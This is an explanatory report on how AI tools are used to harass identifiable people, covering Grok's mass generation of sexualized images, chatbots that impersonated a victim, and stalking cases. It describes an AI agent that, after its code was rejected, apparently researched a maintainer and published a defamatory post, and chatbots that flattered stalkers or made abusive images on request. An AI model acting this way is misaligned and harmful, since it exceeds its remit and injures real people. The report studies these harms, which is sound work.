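# Preventing AI Systems from Being Used to Harass Identifiable People

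## What counts as using AI to harass an identifiable person?

AI-assisted harassment is the use of chatbots, image generators and other AI systems to hurt, frighten, shame or discredit a particular real person. It includes sexualized pictures made from ordinary photographs, streams of abusive messages, and false accusations of crimes or misconduct. AI systems can also cause similar harm when no person intends it. Language models sometimes generate damaging falsehoods about people, and in at least one case an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, seems to have attacked a man on its own initiative.

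AI has mainly made harassment cheaper and easier. Many of the tools cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and allow anonymous use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Nobody has good figures on how often people use them to harass others. In one survey cited by the review, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Most of the other evidence comes from incident databases and journalists' investigations, and embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting.

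An invented case shows what the subject covers. A man gives a chatbot his former partner's name, her photograph and her employer's name. He asks for a rude poem about her, then a letter to her employer accusing her of stealing from customers, which he knows is false. Finally, he asks for a sexualized version of the photograph.

### The basic terms

An identifiable person is a real individual whom others can recognize from a name, a face, or a set of details such as job, town and family ties. A person can be identifiable without being named, like the elderly man at a given house number who drives a Porsche Cayenne, an example from *Can we identify an individual directly from the information we have?* by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *What are identifiers and related factors?* adds that whether a name identifies someone depends on the context. Loughborough University's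 *How identifiable is your data?* separates direct identification, by a name or an image, from indirect identification, where someone links a job title, a workplace or a health condition with other sources. These definitions come from data protection law, but they work well for harassment too. A filter that searched only for names would miss an attack on "the new maths teacher at the village school who has just got divorced", even though everyone in the village would know who it was.

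Targeting means aiming an output at one identifiable person in order to hurt, frighten, shame or discredit them. A birthday poem can identify a woman without targeting her. A rude poem about her targets her if the user means to wound her with it. The wording may not reveal that purpose, because friends often write each other rude poems.

In law, harassment is usually a pattern. The UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment if the person pursuing it knows, or ought to know, that it does. In *Stalking or Harassment*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors in England and Wales that this requires conduct on at least two occasions. The acts need not be alike, but a few incidents far apart in time are harder to treat as one course of conduct. The US federal stalking statute, published on govinfo, also covers a course of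 conduct by electronic means, but the offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to spy on the victim for one of those purposes. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be of a kind that would cause substantial emotional distress. The statutory definition of a course of conduct, reproduced by FindLaw, is a pattern of two or more acts with a continuity of purpose.

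So one rude poem, sent once, is probably not harassment under either statute, but the poem, the letter and the picture together may well be if the man uses them. The company behind the chatbot is badly placed to notice, because it sees only his requests, perhaps spread over several conversations, and not what he later posts online or pushes through her letterbox.

The letter to the employer involves a different kind of wrong, defamation. Defamation is a false statement of fact that is made to someone other than its subject and damages the subject's reputation. Courts add further requirements, which vary by country. The accusation of theft fits this definition because it is false, the employer reads it, and its target may lose her job over it. The poem does not fit if it only calls her vain and tedious, because no one could disprove that. Pictures can also defame. The *International AI Safety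 Report 2026* lists fake scenes of sex or drug use, released to wreck a career or drive a person out of public life, as a form of defamation.

If the man had asked for a resignation letter in her name, that would have been impersonation, which means passing off words, a voice or an image as hers. The CPS notes that English law lists publishing material that purports to come from the victim as an example of stalking. Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, typically so that strangers can find or contact them. A home address is the obvious example, but many other details count. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful material in frontier language models, sorts its doxxing samples into clusters that include location and movements (414 samples), accounts linked across platforms (290), workplace and school records (207) and family ties (110). Much of this involves combining facts that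 were harmless separately.

The altered photograph would be a nonconsensual sexual image, meaning a real or generated nude or sexualized picture or video of a real person that is made or shared without consent. Nudification is the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or near-nude image. Making such a picture and sharing it are separate acts, and under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), consent to one does not imply consent to the other. The Act treats a person as identifiable if an image shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. It counts a generated image as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. A crude cartoon of the woman would fall outside that definition, though it could still humiliate her at work.

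### What the software does

A language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It does not look anything up unless it is connected to a search tool or a database. The same process therefore produces both true and false sentences about a person, in the same confident tone.

An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction and generates a new picture that keeps some features of the original and makes up the rest. In a nudified image, the model keeps the victim's face and generates a plausible body using patterns from its training images, so the result reveals nothing about the victim's actual body. That is little comfort to the victim, because the image still shows their real face.

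A classifier sorts content into categories, such as harassing or not harassing, rather than generating text or images. It usually gives each item a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the item. A low threshold lets less abuse through but also blocks a good deal of innocent material.

### Three situations

The man in the example means to do harm, and harassment law is largely about people like him. In other cases, nobody intends any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse of AI from malfunction. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted the AI harms that Reddit users described over 18 months and likewise found causes ranging from deliberate misuse to misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended. For harm to identifiable people, it helps to divide malfunction further into cases where a system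 only produces a falsehood and cases where it also acts against someone.

When someone uses a model to harass another person, the user could have refrained, and the company running the model could have refused the request, blocked the result or never offered the function. Whether the company offers the function matters a great deal. Some of the Reddit users in *Move Fast and Mend Things* report that they became targets of "revenge porn" after a widely used AI tool gained a feature for removing people's clothes in photographs and posting the results publicly. The harassers' ill will presumably predated the feature. The mass production of sexualized images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also depended on what a product allowed. If the user instead runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, no company can refuse the request or block the picture.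 In that case, the people who trained and released the model could have prevented the harm, but they would have had to act months or years earlier.

A model can also invent a damaging falsehood unasked. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In February 2026 the news site Ars Technica retracted an article because its writer's AI tool had hallucinated quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, according to *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026). On that account, nobody set out to hurt Shambaugh, so a rule against harassing people would not have prevented the false quotations. The model's developer could have trained it to quote accurately or to admit ignorance, and the writer and editors could have checked the quotations with Shambaugh.

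In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes rejecting a code change that an agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information, and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarized the affair on 12 February, noted that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post.

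The operator who had set up the agent later came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs and blog about its work, and supervising it with replies of five to ten words. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. Shambaugh finds this account broadly credible. He puts the odds that the agent acted without instruction at 75%, partly because it was active for 59 hours straight and published long posts faster than a human could have researched and written them. The remaining 25% covers the cases in which a person chose to attack him, with 20% for the operator having directed or approved the attack and 5% for a human posing as an AI.

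The operator had the best chance to prevent it, by reading the post before it was published. The makers of OpenClaw, the free software on which the agent ran, could have required human approval before the agent published anything. The companies that supplied the underlying models were less able to prevent it, because the operator switched between several models and no company could see all of the agent's activity. Shambaugh stresses that no central party can shut such agents down, because the software already runs on a great many personal computers. Stalking and harassment law fits the case poorly. A careless operator lacks the intent that the US stalking statute requires. The English Act also covers people who ought to have known that their conduct was harassment, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that there was a course of conduct and that the operator, rather than the agent, had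 pursued it.

### Where prevention can act

A product such as ChatGPT joins several models to filters, web access and an interface, and its output then travels through other companies' services. That leaves many places to intervene, roughly in this order:

- In training, developers choose what a model learns from. They can leave sexual images out of the data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an increasingly effective barrier to making intimate images of real people.
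- The model itself can refuse. After the main training, developers reward answers they want and penalize ones they do not, so that the model declines to write the false letter.
- Filters, often classifiers, can check the user's request before the model receives it and the result before the user does.
- Product design settles what is possible at all: whether the tool edits photographs of strangers, whether one click posts the result publicly, whether an agent may publish without approval.
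- Account enforcement means warning, restricting or suspending users. A company that looks across a user's conversations has some chance of noticing a course of conduct that no single request would reveal.
- Removal after publication falls to the sites that host the material. In the United States, Congress has given covered platforms 48 hours from a valid request to take down a nonconsensual intimate image, and requires reasonable efforts to find identical copies.
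- Law can punish the person responsible, compensate the victim, or oblige companies to do any of the above.

Removal is the most familiar of these, and the weakest on its own. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map 11 technologies that people use to create, find, host and make money from AI-generated intimate images. The paper's case for coordinated prevention is that taking down one image, app or website leaves the rest of that system in place.

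Where to intervene also depends on the situation. Suspending accounts and threatening prosecution may deter the vengeful former partner, but they don't prevent hallucinations. Those have to be addressed through training and through how the product presents claims about people. With an agent, prevention depends mostly on what it is allowed to do without asking.

### What a safeguard has to leave alone

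A ban on all critical or unflattering content about real people would block legitimate writing along with harassment. It would be the simplest safeguard, and it would stop all three of the man's requests, but it would also stop a reporter from using AI to summarize a mayor's conviction for bribery. That summary names a person, accuses them of a crime and damages their reputation, but it is legitimate because it is true and the public has an interest in it. The AI would also have to refuse a satirist who wanted a rude poem about a head of government and an employee with a truthful complaint about a manager who withholds wages.

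Congress made exceptions even for intimate images, where the case for a flat ban is strongest. The criminal provisions of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* exempt good-faith disclosures made to the police, in court filings, for medical purposes or to report unlawful content. They also do not cover depictions of adults that are a matter of public concern.

The woman in the example may need the chatbot more than anyone. The CPS advises stalking victims to keep a timed and dated record of events, including any witnesses and the suspect's appearance, clothing and vehicle. Suppose she asks the chatbot to organize her notes for a police statement. She will name a private individual, describe where he has been and what he drives, and repeatedly accuse him of a crime. A crude filter would detect signs of both doxxing and defamation. The same guidance warns prosecutors that stalkers sometimes use other people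 to make spurious complaints about their victims to the authorities. Ideally, the chatbot would refuse only the false accusations, but his letter and her statement can look much the same, and a chatbot usually has no way to check which is true.

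## How did Grok come to produce sexualized images of real people on a mass scale?

Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has shared an owner with the social network X since March 2025. Around New Year 2026, X users began replying to strangers' photographs with requests that Grok undress the people in them, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. In nine days it posted about 4.4 million images. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of its images from around that time were sexualized, according to the two main estimates.

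In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada distinguishes three ways of using Grok. The @Grok account replies publicly in a thread on X when a user mentions it. "Grok on X" is a chatbot inside X, and standalone Grok is a separate app and website. Images made in Grok on X or standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares them.

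### How the surge began

The @Grok account could edit photographs from about April 2025, and in July xAI gave all three versions of Grok a new model, Grok Imagine, that was better at preserving the original face. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took the user to the standalone site, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

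Most of the abuse that caused the outcry went through the @Grok account instead. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures include posts in which users only asked the chatbot a question, but in at least a quarter of the posts, users asked for an image. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

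xAI told the Commissioner that it learned of the problem on 28 December and began investigating that day. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them.

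The fad predated Musk's own bikini picture, and the company already knew about it. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests to undress people had been multiplying throughout December. Musk's picture probably contributed to the fourteenfold increase, however. The Edit Image button is a weaker explanation for the jump because it arrived a week earlier, when volumes were still fairly low, though it may have taught people that they could edit strangers' photographs.

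Olson's *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (2026) describes how Julie Yukari posted a New Year's Eve picture of herself in a red dress with her cat, and within hours AI-generated nudes of her had spread across X. A 23-year-old pre-med student who gave her name as Maddie woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had altered a picture of her and her boyfriend at a bar. One had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had then asked for something that covered even less. "I felt hopeless, helpless and just disgusted," she told Bloomberg, in a story The Star published as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). She and her friends reported the images and never heard back. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

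### What X made easy

Nudification tools had existed for years, but someone who wanted to humiliate a particular woman had to find a tool, give it her picture, and find somewhere to post the result. On X, they could do all of this with one short reply. Grok would edit a picture regardless of who had posted it or who was in it, and X and xAI had no process for checking whether the person pictured had agreed. The editing was also free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

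For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting far more than 43,000 sexualized pictures a day, although the numbers are not equivalent because a video takes more work than a picture.

People could do very little to stop Grok from sexualizing their photographs. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that she tried blocking Grok and posted that she did not consent, but neither worked. Some users seemed to treat the pictures she had published as permission to generate others. One mentioned her history of cancer in a request. Her work depends on X, so she could not simply leave.

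The altered picture appeared in the thread beneath the victim's own post, where her friends and followers were likely to see it. Other users could also see the short prompt that had produced it and ask for something worse, as the second stranger did to Maddie. An influencer who goes by BBJess said the images of her became worse after she criticized them on X. When other victims argued with Grok in the replies, it often generated an apology and a promise to remove the picture, but in many cases the picture stayed up. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) traced one such apology to a user's prompt, at a time when xAI itself had said nothing for days.

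xAI had also marketed Grok as permissive. Musk promoted it as more fun and irreverent than other chatbots, and from August 2025 a "Spicy" mode let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on the standalone site. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", in line with R-rated films, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The trouble with that policy is that a model able to draw an imaginary adult naked can usually do the same to a real one, so everything depends on the software telling them apart. SpaceX, which became the parent of xAI's holding company in February 2026, warned investors in May that Grok's permissive modes carried heightened risks, among them "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

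It is hard to say how much the marketing contributed. It probably attracted users who wanted this sort of material, but the public replies would have spread the idea even on a chatbot known for refusing sexual requests.

Musk and the two companies put the responsibility on users. At first Musk defended people's right to generate what they liked within the law, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. On 3 January he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X and xAI later told the Canadian Commissioner that "adversarial users" had purposely circumvented their safeguards, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Some users surely did try to get around the filters, but circumvention is an unconvincing explanation for most of the images, given the plain requests that Bouchaud documented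 and the reporters' tests described below.

The companies could have foreseen the problem. In its privacy assessment, xAI noted that people might use a model for sexual exploitation, but rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk given its safeguards. It did not consider that many users might do this at once. xAI also did not assess the @Grok account separately, because it considered the account only another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed, because everyone with access to a thread can see what @Grok posts there.

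### How many images there were

Four outside parties counted the images: Bouchaud, The New York Times, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Bloomberg published Oh's figures, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. All four counts cover only images on X and exclude any that people made privately in the standalone app.

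| Count | Period | Material examined | What counted as sexualized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, sorted by a Google vision model, with a manual check of 100 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images; no estimate of a total |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by the @Grok account | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of Grok's images overall |
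| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with a manual check of some | An image of a woman that a model judged to be sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000, with AI-assisted sorting | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |

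The Times and CCDH each measured the share of sexualized images in a sample and multiplied it by the number of images Grok had posted over the whole period. CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample of 20,000. A random sample that large gives the share to within about one percentage point, apart from any sorting mistakes, so chance cannot explain the gap between the Times's total of 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million. The difference in dates explains little of the gap, because CCDH's longer period added only about 200,000 images of all kinds.

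The two estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's images, leaving out the men would lower its figure from 65% to about 53%, closing roughly half of the gap with the Times's 41%. Different definitions probably explain the rest. CCDH counted any image of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear, as sexualized. The Times used a model to classify whether each picture of a woman was sexual, and described its estimate as conservative.

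This also means that IBTimes UK overstates the CCDH result when it refers to three million "explicit" images. Many of them would have shown someone in a bikini. Being put in a bikini by a stranger can be humiliating, but most readers would not call the image explicit.

Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. If 85% of the images that day were sexualized, 6,700 an hour implies a total of about 7,900 an hour, whereas the Times data average more than 20,000. Grok may have produced fewer images than usual that day, or Oh may have captured only part of the output; Bloomberg did not describe her method in enough detail to tell. Even so, her figure is far higher than the average of 79 new undressing images an hour that she found for the other five leading websites for such content over the same day.

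Minors account for a small share of the images. Bouchaud's model classified 2% of all images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. CCDH classed 0.5% of its sample as sexualized images of likely children.

None of these groups could check consent or confirm that each picture showed a real person. Their counts could therefore include women who asked for bikini pictures of themselves and women the model had made up, as well as people like Maddie. Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in only 6% of the images and inferred that most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined requests rather than images. Of 1,625 abusive requests collected on 7 January, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualized. The number of different people shown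 in the millions of pictures is unknown, since users could make dozens from one photograph.

### Which restrictions worked

On 8 January, or 9 January according to some reports, the @Grok account stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that on 8 January it also blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X did not announce a block of this kind until 14 January, when its safety team wrote that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers.

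In the same post, X said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes in jurisdictions where such images are illegal. The restriction would apply to both the @Grok account and Grok on X (Matthews, The Washington Times, 2026). X did not name the jurisdictions.

By then Grok was already producing far fewer sexualized images. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around Christmas to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. According to Conger and colleagues, the total number of images also dropped significantly after X limited the feature to subscribers.

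The paywall and the block on sexualized requests began on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make requests, but there is no obvious reason why it should change what the remaining users request, unless subscribers were already less likely to ask for sexualized images. The paywall therefore probably explains much of the fall in the total number of images, and the block most of the fall in the sexualized share. Daily figures for each type of user would settle the question, but only the companies have complete ones.

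The effect of the location limit is even less clear, because none of these measurements isolates it. On the @Grok account, it was added to a block that was supposed to apply everywhere. In Grok on X, the announced protection applied only where the images were already illegal.

Outside the public account, the restrictions worked much less well. Matthews reported that free users could still alter pictures through the Edit Image button on 15 January. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended its block to Grok on X and standalone Grok on 14 January, but tests by nine Reuters reporters suggest the extension was not very effective. The reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and said the subjects had not agreed to any editing, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

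Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. xAI's reply to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI's competitors had evidently found ways to prevent at least this much.

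xAI later stopped people without a subscription from using the Imagine tab of standalone Grok, and told the Commissioner that it had become better at identifying requests to remove or alter clothing. In March, X reported that the measures taken so far had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The Commissioner objected that nobody outside could tell what number X had halved. The Commissioner also criticized the delay: the companies started their crisis protocol on 28 December, yet introduced the main technical restrictions more than ten days later, by which time Grok had posted millions of images.

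### What continued after January

In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted publicly on X over the previous month, according to NCOSE (2026), a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. In some, Grok had changed women's clothes to more revealing ones. X responded that it prohibits users from generating nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people.

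Two months later, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's standalone site and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos, some photorealistic, of celebrities and a politician, IBTimes UK reported. Users had shared a few of them on X just days before. One video on X showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes. xAI and X did not answer Wired's questions, but the material disappeared from both sites soon afterwards.

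Despite these findings, the January restrictions seem to have had some effect. Reporters who searched for such pictures found dozens, far fewer than the thousands an hour that had appeared in public threads. Researchers told Wired that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. But five months after X announced its block, it still took journalists to get this material removed.

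On 11 June, the Canadian Commissioner declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved because the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, published the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) treats the European Commission's investigation as a test that European regulators have yet to pass.

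Far less is known about what people make in private. AI Forensics, which worked with Wired on the standalone site in January, analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of political figures. These conversations can't be used to estimate a total, because those that people share or leave accessible may be very different from the rest. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. When the Canadian Commissioner asked xAI to estimate how many harmful deepfakes had been made with standalone Grok, the company said it had no reliable way to do so.

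## How have chatbots and agents been used to stalk, impersonate and abuse people in words?

Abuse in words is harder to count than the pictures Grok posted. Researchers could collect those pictures from public threads, but a stalker usually uses a chatbot in private, then emails the result or posts it under a false name. The victim may never learn that software wrote it. Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is. The evidence comes mainly from criminal cases, lawsuits and victims' accounts, which describe a few people in detail and probably overrepresent the most extreme cases.

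### Chatbots that posed as a victim

James Florence, an IT professional from Massachusetts, spent about 16 years harassing women he knew. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 and admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he created at least three chatbots that posed as one of the women, whom prosecutors call Victim 1. He gave the chatbots her name, her image and details of her private and working life. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" Florence used sites such as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, where people design chatbot characters and can make them sexually explicit, according to GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots*.

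Florence had impersonated women for years without chatbots. In 2011 he was putting victims' faces on other women's nude bodies, and in 2017 he posted an advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from Victim 1. The chatbots could do more than an advertisement, which is the same for every reader and needs someone to answer the replies. They could talk to any number of strangers in her name, at any hour, without Florence being there. They may also have been more convincing, since a man with doubts could ask them questions and get plausible answers.

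It is unclear how much harm the chatbots did by themselves. By August 2024, Victim 1 had received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. But Florence had also posted Victim 1's name, pictures or personal details on at least 15 websites, and prosecutors did not determine which messages came from people who had talked to the chatbots.

The best time to stop the chatbots was when Florence set them up. They could give out the woman's address only because he had supplied it, and a real street address is unusual in a fictional character's description. The sites could have blocked profiles that contained one or had an employee review them. Once the chatbots were set up, someone had to find and report them, and reports do not always work. Twitter refused a request to remove an account in which Florence impersonated another of his victims, and the account was still public in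 February 2025.

In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release for seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he had used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms and shared thousands of fake sexual images, so the sentence gives little idea of the penalty he would have received for using the chatbots alone. Many of the women were still hearing from strangers who had come across the material.

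### A chatbot that encouraged a stalker

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. His victims were 11 women in five states, several of whom worked at gyms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) describes how he turned up at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. He violated protection orders that two of the women had obtained.

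Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", according to the indictment quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. He said ChatGPT encouraged him to keep making his podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant money. He said it also advised him to keep messaging women and to look for a wife in places such as athletic communities.

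Much of this is Dadig's own version of what ChatGPT wrote, which he had an obvious motive to make flattering, and it is unclear what he had told the chatbot about himself. Several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him for harassing women, starting in the summer of 2024. The bans made otherwise banal advice to meet women at the gym dangerous, but ChatGPT could not take them into account unless he mentioned them. The talk of haters is harder to excuse, because one reply he quoted was that people were "literally organizing around your name, good or bad", so he had evidently given the chatbot some reason to ask why they were angry.

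ChatGPT seems to have given Dadig approval at a time when women were rejecting him and gyms were throwing him out. Prosecutors did not allege that it wrote the threats, and nobody can say whether he would have stopped without its approval. TribLive reported that his lawyer told the court Dadig had been severely mentally ill, with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three hospital stays that fall. The police and courts had clearer warnings than OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because they had the women's complaints and the protection orders. Dadig got around gym bans and police reports by moving to another city.

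In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

### What a victim told OpenAI

The main issue in a California lawsuit is what OpenAI did after it was warned. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her. Her lawyers filed the allegations on 9 April in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026). She does not have his chat logs, so her account relies on documents he sent her and emails to OpenAI on which he copied her.

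The man had come to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. After Doe ended the relationship, he allegedly asked GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had found too sycophantic, to assess her. It produced dozens of reports styled as clinical evaluations. One scored her on twelve dimensions, including truthfulness, and gave her 26% overall. Another gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96%. He sent such material to her family, friends, business associates and managers.

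ChatGPT allegedly helped the man write more insults and made them look like expert work. A manager who would delete a rant might at least read a scored report. ChatGPT's praise also seems to have influenced the man himself. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

Doe's lawyers quote emails that, if genuine, establish much of what OpenAI knew and when:

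- On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day.
- On 29 August, it restored the account and apologized for an incorrect deactivation.
- By 31 August, he had emailed its safety team a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. The team's reply dealt only with his subscription.
- On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI. She gave the man's name and email address, described him as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT, and asked for a permanent ban.
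- On 14 November, OpenAI's support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said they were reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

The man's messages then became threatening. On 31 December he left a voicemail suggesting she might not walk away "with your legs intact", and a week later he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and an armed assault. A court found him mentally unfit to stand trial. On 8 April the criminal court ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

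The August events are weaker evidence against OpenAI than Doe's lawyers suggest. OpenAI had flagged the account for weapons, not for anything to do with Doe. The lawyers also fault the employee who restored the account for overlooking conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But their evidence for that title is a screenshot the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee made the decision.

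OpenAI's handling of the November report is much harder to excuse. By then a named victim had told the company who was harassing her and how, and an employee who opened the account would probably have found both the reports and the violent titles. A ban might not have stopped him, since he could have turned to another chatbot, but it would have taken OpenAI very little effort.

OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the November emails, unless the company meant something narrower, such as the man's release. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. A separate warrant had been issued for the man's arrest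 for misdemeanor electronic harassment and stalking, according to the court filing quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

A month later, in May, OpenAI alerted the FBI to the chats of another user, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). Over about two months, Zhou had written of plans to rape, kidnap and kill his ex-girlfriend, and had named weapons he claimed to have bought. Detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages she had saved and found details that pointed to him. In August he pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means that no formal conviction is entered, and imposed eight years of probation and a ban on contacting her.

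The difference may lie in what the two men typed. Zhou described violence in plain terms, which a safety system can look for. The reports about Doe were cruel and humiliating, but the ones her lawyers describe contained no threats. A reviewer who didn't know the people involved might have taken them for a man's attempt to make sense of a breakup. Doe supplied the missing context in her own report.

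### Abuse that Grok posted itself

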